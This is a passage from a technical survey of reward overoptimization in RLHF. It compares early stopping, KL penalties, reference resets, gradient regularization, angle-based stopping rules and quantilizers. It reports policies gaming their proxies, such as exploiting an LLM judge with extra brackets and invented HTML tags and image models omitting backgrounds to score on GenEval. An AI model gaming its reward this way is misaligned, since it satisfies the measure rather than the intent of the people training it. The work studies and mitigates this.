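| Fast direction (s = 1) | 1 | 1.82 | 1 |

Stopping early removes over 99% of the error when the flaw is in the slow direction. If the flaw is in the fast direction and the true pattern is in the slow one, the stopped run learns nearly all of the flaw and less than a tenth of the true pattern, which is worse than not training or training to the end. No stopping time works well in this case, because the error never falls noticeably below 1.

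A ridge penalty doesn't solve this either. With λ = 0.1, the model learns 91% of the fit in the fast direction and 9% in the slow one, regardless of which direction contains the flaw. Collecting more examples of the same kind reduces the noise but leaves δ unchanged.

Stopping early therefore protects against a systematic flaw only if the flaw is learned slowly, and there is no general reason to expect that. Length bias could easily be learned quickly, because responses vary so much in length. The speed also depends on the choice of units. In a linear model, measuring length in hundreds of words instead of single words divides the curvature in the length direction by 10,000, so the same flaw could be learned quickly with one unit and slowly with the other.

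### Stopping the reward model early

In RLHF, early stopping is most conventionally used in training the reward model, which has to fit noisy human choices. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) analyses a case with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison.

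If it does, the loss on that comparison keeps falling as C's lead over A grows, so training to convergence pushes the lead towards infinity. A policy that maximizes this reward will choose C, which has a true reward of 0. In the earlier bell-curve example, every response's score was equally noisy, and the noise never lowered true reward on average. Here C's score is far noisier than the others, and the policy selects C because of that noise.

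A single gradient step avoids the mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all responses start with equal scores, the gap between any two after one step is proportional to the difference in their net wins (comparisons won minus comparisons lost). Suppose A beats B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, as the model predicts, and loses its only comparison with C. A then has 461 net wins, C has 1 and B has −462, so A still scores far higher than the other two.

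This is the favourable case from the two-direction example. The fewer comparisons a pair has, the flatter the loss is along the gap between its two scores, so the error about C lies in a slow direction.

However, a single step also undervalues good responses that few raters have compared. A response that wins all 50 of its comparisons scores lower than one that wins 600 out of 1,000, because it has 50 net wins and the other has 200. A single step also doesn't correct a consistent bias. If raters favour longer answers throughout the data, those answers collect net wins, so even the first step raises their scores. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure they studied to variance in the preference data, but acknowledge that bias may also contribute.

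Training to convergence causes a similar problem in more realistic models. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied models with more parameters than examples in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. With enough data, stopping at the right time brings the loss on new examples close to the best achievable, but at convergence that loss is infinite because the model's probabilities become far too confident.

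Developers usually train reward models for one epoch, or one pass through the comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls this common practice but notes that several groups got strong results with two or more epochs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained a reward model from a 72-billion-parameter language model, tried longer schedules and got the best results from a single epoch. *Command A* (2025) reports a "catastrophic collapse in performance" during a second epoch and attributes it to memorization. Its developers instead trained in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality samples, then on 350,000 better ones.

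Zhu and colleagues suggest that their one-step result explains this custom, but an epoch of 100,000 comparisons in batches of 256 takes about 390 steps. A simpler reason to stop after one epoch is that every comparison in the first epoch is new to the model, whereas from the second epoch onwards the model can lower its loss by memorizing individual answers.

A policy can still overoptimize a reward model whose training was stopped at the right time. Zhu and colleagues also trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, so they kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. When they trained a policy against that version with PPO, the true reward still began to fall within a few thousand steps.

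Their alternative method gradually replaces each recorded human choice with the reward model's own predicted probability. With the resulting reward model, true reward kept rising over the same training period. This method also needs a stopping point because, in the simple setting with a fixed list of responses, running it to convergence gives every response the same reward.

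## Does the equivalence carry over to training a policy on a reward?

The equivalence carries over exactly in an idealized case, whereas for ridge regression it is not exact. Real training departs from that case, and experiments give conflicting results on how much the departures matter.

Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every output y by exp(η r(y)), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

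π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y) exp(η r(y)).

The rescaling divides every probability by the same number, so it leaves their ratios alone. Starting from the reference policy, k updates therefore give

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(kη r(y)).

This is exponential tilting with strength t = kη. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β is also a tilt, with t = 1/β. An unpenalized run that stops after k updates therefore reaches the same policy as a run trained to convergence with a KL penalty of weight 1/(kη). At η = 0.01, stopping after 200 updates is equivalent to using a penalty weight of 0.5.

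A short proof in *Advanced Policies* (2020) shows why the tilted policy is the best one. Call it π*, and let Z be the number that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Then r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z, and substituting this for r gives

average reward − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π = π* and lowers the total for any other policy. So no policy with the same or smaller KL divergence from the reference earns more proxy reward than π*.

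The natural policy gradient algorithm makes exactly this update when the policy has a separate parameter for each output. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change rather than how much the parameters change. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) describes each update as maximizing η times the average reward minus the KL divergence from the current policy. Making k of these updates from the reference policy therefore gives the same policy as maximizing kη times the average reward minus the KL divergence from the reference.

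The update also never reduces an output's probability to zero, a property that *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) relies on. An exploit that the reference policy produces once in a million responses can therefore still be sampled throughout training.

### An example with three outputs

Take a policy with three possible outputs. A is common and useless, B is less common and good, and C is a rare exploit. Their reference probabilities are 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −3.

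| Tilt t | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Proxy reward | True reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.229 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.434 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.604 | 0.123 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.582 | 0.321 | 1.22 | −0.38 | 2.67 |

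Each unit of tilt multiplies B's odds relative to A by 2.7 and C's by 7.4. At first B gains more probability because it starts 99 times as common as C, but C eventually gains more because its odds grow faster. True reward peaks at 0.35 near t = 2.26 and drops below zero at t = 3.5. A developer could reach the peak by stopping after 226 updates at η = 0.01, or by finishing a run with β = 0.44, but couldn't find either setting from the proxy reward, because it rises throughout.

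In the idealized case, a penalty changes the reward from r to r − β log(π/π₀). When the policy has tilt t, this equals (1 − βt)r plus a constant, so the next update adds η(1 − βt) to the tilt instead of η. The penalized run therefore passes through the same policies as the unpenalized one, but more slowly, and levels off at t = 1/β. With β = 0.25, it reaches the peak after 333 updates instead of 226, then continues towards t = 4, where true reward is −0.38. In this setting, a penalty that is too weak only postpones the damage. This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that a penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping did.

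### What a step count means in real training

Ordinary policy gradients move rare outputs slowly at first. Give each output its own adjustable number θ_y, and make its probability proportional to exp(θ_y). The ordinary gradient then moves θ_y by

η π(y) (r(y) − J),

where J is the current average proxy reward. The natural gradient drops the factor π(y). In the example, that factor makes C's number move 47 times more slowly than B's on the first update, even though C has the highest proxy reward.

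The two gradients also have different convergence guarantees. With the natural gradient and a constant step size, the gap to the best possible reward after k steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/k. For the ordinary gradient, the corresponding theorem in the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees only that the policy converges to the best possible reward eventually, without giving a rate. The ordinary gradient's slow start helps when the rare output is an exploit, but it is a drawback when the rare output is the right answer to a hard problem, which is the case *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses.

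In the three-output example, stopping early works far better than a KL penalty. With exact gradients and small steps, true reward reaches 0.90 when the learning rate times the number of updates is about 13, and C still has a probability of about 0.001. C dominates only when that product reaches about 14,000. A finished run with a KL penalty ends at a tilted policy whichever algorithm trains it, and no tilted policy here has a true reward above 0.35.

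That result depends on the exploit being rare. If C started at 0.099 and B at 0.001, a policy trained with the ordinary gradient would learn the exploit first. Early stopping in linear regression has the same weakness, since it protects only against flaws that the model learns slowly.

Adaptive optimizers change the count again. Adam, the usual choice for large networks, divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. A parameter with a steady gradient of 0.001 then moves about as fast as one with a steady gradient of 1, which cancels the slow start. In the idealized limit, every parameter moves by exactly η per update, in the direction of its gradient.

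| Update rule in the three-output example | Highest true reward | Learning rate × updates at the peak | Learning rate × updates when true reward falls below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient (exact tilting) | 0.35 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary gradient | above 0.99 | about 5,500 | about 14,000 |
| Idealized Adam | 0.95 | 3.4 | 5.2 |

Every row uses the same rewards, reference policy and starting point, so a safe step count for one optimizer implies very little about a safe count for another.

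Adam also makes the effect of a given number of updates depend much less on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the tilt per update in the idealized case, but hardly changes the size of Adam's steps. Many training recipes, including GRPO, also rescale the rewards themselves. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) uses a variant of Adam and divides each batch's advantages (how much better each sample did than expected) by their standard deviation. If that standard deviation shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05 during a run, a given advantage counts four times as much at the end as at the start. A hundred late updates can then optimize the policy more strongly than a hundred early ones.

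Networks also share parameters across outputs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies a simple policy of this kind, in which each output has a fixed list of features φ(y) and its score is φ(y)·θ. An update then moves the score of output z by

η Σ π(y) (r(y) − J) φ(y)·φ(z),

summed over all outputs y, so rewarding one output also raises others that resemble it.

Suppose every feature list has length 1, B and C overlap by 0.5, and A overlaps with neither. On the first update, C gains 23 times as much from its resemblance to B as from its own reward. An exploit that resembles good behaviour can therefore quickly become more likely even while the policy hardly ever produces it. A length exploit might work this way if raising the probability of good long answers also raises the probability of bad, longer ones.

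The network also shares parameters across prompts, so training on one prompt tilts the answers to another. No single value of t then describes the policy, and the network may not be able to represent the tilted policy.

### Does a KL penalty only delay the hacking?

Liang, Zhang and Yang report results that match the idealized case's prediction. They trained two versions of Stable Diffusion for 300 rounds of four updates each. One of their rewards was GenEval, which automatically checks that a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Models trained on GenEval alone drew the right objects but simplified the composition and often left out the background.

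A KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but hacking looked similar in penalized and unpenalized runs when they reached comparable rewards. Liang and colleagues conclude that the penalty "primarily changes the optimization timescale". They give no measurements for this comparison, so it rests on their judgement of the images. Adding a human-preference reward delayed the shortcuts and made them less severe. The shortcuts could still dominate with enough training, so Liang and colleagues recommend early stopping as a safeguard.

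*Flow-GRPO* (2025) concludes the opposite about a similar kind of model. Based on learning curves from three tasks, it says that a KL penalty is "not empirically equivalent to early stopping". With a suitable penalty, the model kept its image quality and reached the same reward as without one, but took longer. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates scores for these models. ImageReward, like PickScore, is a model of human preference, and the training did not use either of them or the aesthetic score.

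| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval (proxy) | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.63 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |

At least one of these runs must have departed from exact tilting, because two exactly tilted policies with the same average proxy reward would be the same policy.

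A likely reason is that many different policies can score 0.95 on GenEval, which checks objects and ignores backgrounds. The tilted policy has drifted the least of these. Nothing steers an unpenalized run toward that policy, and the run can keep changing things that GenEval doesn't measure. A penalty counteracts those changes while lowering the reward only slightly. However, the table doesn't show how much stopping early would have helped, since a checkpoint from when the unpenalized run first reached 0.95 might have looked better.

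Later results are mostly consistent with Flow-GRPO's. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), a penalty of weight 0.01 during GenEval training reduced hacking and raised most of the other scores. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained on several rewards at once, and a penalty of weight 0.001 reduced early hacking without lowering any of the final rewards.

*NormGuard* (2026) tested the timescale explanation on a different kind of penalty, which restrains drift in magnitude but not in direction. Stopping the ordinary run earlier didn't account for the improvement, which suggests that the penalty did more than slow training down. The improvement also appeared at every strength of KL penalty tested. For image models, then, the kind of drift a method restrains seems to matter as well as the amount.

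### When the reference moves

A KL penalty caps the tilt at 1/β only if the reference stays where it is. Some methods update the reference during training, because a policy that has moved a long way is hard to compare with its starting point. Zhu, Wang and colleagues work out the consequence, which they call accumulated tilting. If the reference is replaced with the newly trained policy after every epoch, and each epoch reaches its penalized optimum, then each epoch adds another 1/β of tilt. After K epochs,

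π_K(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(K r(y)/β).

The arithmetic is the same as for k natural-gradient updates. A penalty towards a moving reference is in effect a step size, and the number of epochs, rather than the penalty, limits optimization.

In the three-output example with β = 1, a fixed reference would keep the policy at t = 1 indefinitely. With a moving reference, true reward starts at 0.10 and goes to 0.21, 0.34, 0.24 and −0.38 over four epochs. The usual monitoring would give little warning, because the policy ends each epoch less than 0.2 nats from that epoch's reference, even though after the fourth it is 2.67 nats from the original reference.

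Many methods blend the new policy into the reference gradually instead of replacing the reference. This slows the accumulation of divergence from the original model but doesn't stop it. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues rewarded legible text in images and let the reference follow the policy quickly, training sped up, but the divergence became large and unstable. The images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds.

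DiffusionNFT, an existing method with a moving reference, reached 97% text accuracy in the paper's comparison, but its ImageReward score was −0.81, against 0.87 for the untrained model. DiffusionNFT's results came from an early checkpoint, chosen because later ones were worse, so stopping early did not prevent the drop in ImageReward.

Their remedy is to add a second penalty, with weight β₀, for moving away from the original model. In the idealized case, this restores the cap. Each epoch takes the tilt from t to (1 + βt)/(β + β₀), which converges to 1/β₀ over repeated epochs. With this penalty and some other changes, their own method reached 92% text accuracy and kept ImageReward at 0.87.

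### Why resetting the reference sometimes helps

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that moving the reference can work better than weakening the penalty, although accumulated tilting suggests that it is at best a roundabout way of doing the same thing. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model standing in for the true reward. Every 200 updates, they reset the reference to the current policy. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model scored above the dataset's own.

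| Model | Before reward training | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues derive the same formula as Zhu, Wang and colleagues and test its prediction that five rounds with β = 0.3 should produce the same policy as one finished run with β = 0.06. After 1,200 updates the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score. On the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, none of the fixed penalty weights they tried matched the resets. Lowering the weight to β/i in round i, which gives the same tilt in theory, beat a fixed weight on that model but still did worse than the resets.

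Their explanation depends on where the policy ends up, which the formula doesn't include. A maximum of the proxy reward is sharp if a small change to the policy lowers that reward a lot, and flat if it doesn't. If similar responses always have similar true rewards, a proxy that scores two similar responses very differently must be wrong about that pair.

They turn this into a lower bound on the proxy's error. Let p be the share of response pairs that are similar but have proxy scores more than K apart, and suppose the true rewards of similar responses differ by at most m, with m less than K. The proxy's Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds the best achievable loss by at least

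2(σ(K) − σ(m))² p, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

With K = 3, m = 0.5 and one pair in ten affected, the excess is at least 0.02 nats.

The training records fit this account. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient grew. The gradient shrank significantly only after the reward levelled off, when the sharpness and the proxy's error on the policy's own responses also fell. The next round then began in a region where the proxy was more accurate, a benefit that comes from training longer. Rounds of 400 updates worked better still but required too much compute.

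The result doesn't refute accumulated tilting, because resets still remove the cap and these runs had only a handful of rounds. But the runs show that policies with the same proxy reward can differ a lot in true reward, so counting updates or adding up tilt can't be enough to find the best policy.

### Favouring flat regions directly

Ackermann and colleagues also tried to reach flat regions without resets. Gradient regularization maximizes

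J − γ‖∇J‖²,

the average proxy reward minus a penalty on the squared size of its gradient. To estimate the effect of the penalty cheaply, they compute the gradient, shift the parameters slightly along it, and compute the gradient again. The change between the two shows which way to move to make the gradient smaller. The method has no reference policy and sets no limit on drift.

They compared it with the alternatives on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, using Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results, so the win rates don't directly measure human preferences. They used early stopping, based on the win rate during training, for every reward-trained model in the table.

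| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Early stopping alone | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| With a KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| With a KL penalty and resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| With gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Adding a KL penalty to a run that already stops early gained between 4 and 9 percentage points, which suggests that the penalty isn't just another way of stopping early. Some of that gain may be luck, because most of the penalties were run at several strengths and only the best was kept, while the unpenalized run had no strength to tune. Resets did worse here than on summaries, and beat the plain penalty at only one of the three sizes.

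Gradient regularization helped most when the proxy was easy to exploit. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded a policy of the same size on school mathematics problems. Without regularization, the policy's real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty it rose to 55.5% instead, and with gradient regularization to 67.8%. In similar runs with a smaller policy, the unregularized policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

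On harder mathematics problems with an automatic answer checker, they also tracked accuracy over time. On the hardest fifth of the questions, the unregularized model rose from 11.7% to 15.2% after 250 updates, then fell to 14.3% after 1,000. The regularized model reached 15.4% after 250 updates and 16.2% after 1,000. Stopping the unregularized run at its best checkpoint would have closed about half of the final gap.

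The theory behind gradient regularization is weaker than these results. It assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model chooses among discrete words. It also assumes that, by some measure of similarity, similar answers have similar true reward. One wrong digit can make a mathematical answer worthless, so this assumption may fail on the mathematical tasks where the method did well. A proxy reward can also have a broad, flat maximum where true reward is low. If raters consistently favour flattery, for example, a wide range of flattering replies could all score highly. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make reward hacking worse in such cases.

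## Can theory set the limit in advance?

Theory can set a limit before training starts, but only under an assumption about how wrong the proxy reward can be. One guarantee assumes a maximum angle between the proxy and true rewards. Another uses the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, and a third uses how much harm the reference policy already does.

### A bound on the angle between two rewards

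Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe optimization as movement through a geometric shape. An agent passes through a series of states and chooses an action in each. A policy's occupancy measure η lists how often it takes each action a in each state s, with later steps discounted:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

A policy's average reward is the sum of η(s, a) R(s, a) over all states and actions, where η is the policy's occupancy measure. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize. For every reward function, average reward rises steadily in one direction across this shape.

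With a single decision and three actions, the occupancy measure is the three action probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle. Suppose actions A, B and C have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards of 0, 2 and 1, and the policy starts by choosing evenly among them. The steepest way to raise the proxy reward is to move probability from A to C. This raises the true reward from 1 to 1.33, at which point A has no probability left and the path has reached an edge of the triangle. The only way to raise the proxy reward further is to move probability from B to C, which lowers the true reward back to 1.

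In Karwowski and colleagues' explanation of overoptimization, true reward rises until the path meets a boundary, provided the angle between the two rewards is less than 90° and the path starts inside the polytope. At the boundary the path has to turn, and each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction.

The same picture shows which turns are safe. Suppose the path makes an angle φ with the proxy reward, and the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. The angle between the path and the true reward is then at most φ + θ. True reward can fall only if that exceeds 90°, which means that cos φ is less than sin θ. A developer can calculate cos φ from the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved. The rule is therefore to stop at policy i if the next step would have

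(J₁(i+1) − J₁(i)) / ‖η(i+1) − η(i)‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖,

where J₁ is the average proxy reward and R₁ is the proxy reward vector without any part that is the same for every policy. In the triangle, cos φ is 1 before the edge and 0.5 after it. The rule stops at the edge if θ is more than 30°, and otherwise continues to the corner.

If the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, it can't fall before the stopping point. Karwowski and colleagues also state that the policy at the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. This is correct when the path turns once, but can fail when it turns more than once. For example, with four actions whose proxy rewards are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, and an assumed angle of 25°, the rule stops at a 30–70 split between the two highest-scoring actions. The worst-case gain over choosing evenly among the four is then 0.422 (for a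 true reward vector of length 1), but continuing until the policy always picks the top action gives 0.433.

A separate formula in the paper does find the best worst case among all policies. It maximizes the part of η that lies along the proxy reward, minus tan θ times the part at right angles to it.

### What the angle rule costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on small artificial problems, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, random decision problems and branching trees. They made proxies at a range of angles to the true reward by blending it with an unrelated one. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 trials, and the rule prevented every such drop.

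Early stopping also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem. In about four-fifths of the trials, the true reward would not have dropped anyway, so stopping early could only reduce it. The losses were smaller when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed angle is too small. In the triangle example, where the actual angle is 60°, a developer who assumed 25° would continue past the edge and lose the whole gain. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be as bad as ordinary optimization. Assuming too large an angle is safe but stops the run sooner.

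The angle is also hard to estimate for a language model. For a single prompt, the angle's cosine equals the correlation between proxy and true reward over all possible responses, with each response counted equally. Nearly all of these are responses the model would never write, so samples from the model provide little information about the correlation.

### A budget based on the amount of data

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit from M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In its simplified model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses without any information about reward. If the trained policy stays within K nats of it, the average gain in true reward is at most

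σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The bound's dependence on K, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy, comes from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the trained policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the reference policy. Suppose the reward is normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation σ, and f is the reward minus its reference mean, multiplied by a positive number s. The logarithm is then s²σ²/2, so the gain in average reward is at most K/s + sσ²/2. Choosing s to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K).

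The part that depends on M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the gain can't exceed what the best of those responses would give.

The paper also shows that a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of this upper bound when K and M are large. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses produces a full ranking of them. The policy then takes a random group of about exp(K) suitable responses and picks the highest-ranked.

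The recommended KL budget grows like log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm in the bound is 8.7 nats, and doubling the comparisons adds only 0.7. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, while a larger one adds no guaranteed gain.

However, the formula levels off and never falls. In the paper's setup, the proxy score is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so raising the proxy raises the true reward by the same amount on average. The theory therefore locates the point where gains stop, which may not be where further optimization starts to do harm. It also needs a value for p, which the paper calls a stylized measure.

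In the experiments, the peak gold score was fitted to a + b√(log M), with M between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this fit had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, the √(log M) fit had an R² between 0.947 and 0.992. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M).

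These fits are strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. Over this range √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is almost a straight line when plotted against log M. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so they don't test whether the best KL budget grows like log M.

### How much data would make a limit unnecessary?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a highly capable agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy without restraint. They prove a lower bound on how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward for the result to be safe:

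information ≥ D / a.

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest-to-reach outcome if it tried. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first lands heads with probability equal to the lowest acceptable true reward, and the second with probability roughly equal to the true reward from maximizing an arbitrary, unrelated objective.

Suppose those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, and a is one in a million. D is then 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. Supplying them takes at least 4 million comparisons, because each comparison provides at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic tasks would need far more, because specifying even one outcome could take terabytes.

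The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. An extended version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Reward models depend on generalizing across examples, so the theorem probably overstates how much data they need.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, Goldilocks' Law. Some combination of proxy and exponential tilting strength does better than the best policy chosen with no information, however little information the designer can supply. They name early stopping and staying close to a base policy as practical ways to limit optimization. But the theorem only shows that a suitable combination exists. It doesn't give the strength, or guarantee that a suitable strength exists for any given proxy.

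### A cap on how much likelier anything becomes

Quantilizers need no model of the proxy's errors. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them as a safer alternative to maximizing, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A q-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. No output can then become more than 1/q times likelier than it was. If c(y) is a hidden cost that is never negative, it follows that

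Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(y) c(y).

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times as much harm on average as the reference policy, even if the most harmful outputs are exactly the ones with the highest proxy reward. Among all policies that make no output more than ten times as likely as the reference policy does, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward, because it gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as that limit allows.

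Quantilization can work well in the three-output example used for exponential tilting, where the exploit C starts at a probability of 0.001. A 0.1-quantilizer produces the good output B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time, for a true reward of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for the best possible tilt. The true reward falls to 0.60 at q = 0.01 and to −3 at q = 0.001, where only the exploit is left. A safe q therefore has to be well above the exploit's starting probability.

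Best-of-n sampling also has a limit, because it makes any output at most n times as likely. Best-of-16 can therefore raise the average cost to at most 16 times its original value.

Exponential tilting multiplies the reference policy's probability of each output y by exp(t r(y))/Z, where Z is the average of exp(t r) under the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and B, Z is at least 1, so no output's probability grows by more than a factor of exp(tB). In the idealized case where k updates at learning rate η produce a tilt of t = kη, this bound is exp(kηB). The table uses η = 0.01 and B = 1, and assumes that one in a million of the reference policy's outputs is harmful.

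| Updates | Cap on the ratio | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 3 in a million |
| 500 | 148 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 1 in 45 |
| 1,400 | 1.2 million | no guarantee |

Limiting the number of updates therefore bounds how much more likely an exploit can become, but the bound weakens exponentially as the number of updates grows. It also holds only if training follows exact tilting. Networks that share parameters across outputs can increase an exploit's probability by more than the bound allows.

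Small changes also compound. If every word in a 500-word response becomes 2% more likely, the whole response becomes 20,000 times as likely. An agent that uses a 0.1-quantilizer for each of ten successive choices can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle badly.

### When a ratio cap isn't enough

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee depends on which hidden effects are possible. Suppose that of every 1,000 outputs from the reference policy, one does 1,000 units of hidden good and one does 1,000 units of hidden harm. The average hidden effect is zero, so the reference policy looks harmless. A 0.1-quantilizer could drop the good output and make the harmful one ten times as likely, for an average loss of 10 units per output. Carey proves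 that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only copying the reference policy exactly keeps any guarantee.

Carey also tested approximate quantilizers by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. The quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all three, because the ordinary agents exploited the proxy. In a hopping-robot task, a 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat a network that imitated all the demonstrations. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than such a network in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, which was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

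A tight cap limits rare correct answers as much as rare exploits. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a cap of 10 holds its success rate to 1%. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared an image model trained with Flow-GRPO to the original model on 398 prompts. On average, one image from the trained model was as likely to be correct as the best of about eight from the original, as chosen by a perfect judge. A cap of 8 could therefore have matched the average success rate, given a perfect proxy. But the trained model also solved 20 prompts that the original missed in 128 tries each, and the original solved only half of those when given 1,024 tries.

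### Heavy tails can defeat a KL budget

A limit on KL divergence constrains only the average logarithm of the probability ratio, so the ratio can still be enormous for very rare outputs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a policy can exploit this when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The policy can then reach any average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

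The proof takes all outputs that score above some high threshold x and raises their combined probability to c/x. Each scores at least x, so together they contribute at least c to the average score. As x increases, the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

Suppose the chance of a proxy score above x is 1/x³. Raising the chance of a score above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ adds 15 to the average proxy reward and uses only 0.0003 nats of KL divergence. If the extreme scores are errors, true reward hardly changes, because 99,999 in every 100,000 responses are distributed as before. The outcome is worse if the harm is heavy-tailed, because the same kind of shift can then produce a huge average harm within a tiny KL budget. A cap on the probability ratio would prevent this, because the shift in the example multiplies the probability of extreme scores by 10¹³.

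Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked close to a bell curve, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best example 1% of the time would have diverged from the original policy by 13 nats but raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out more extreme cases.

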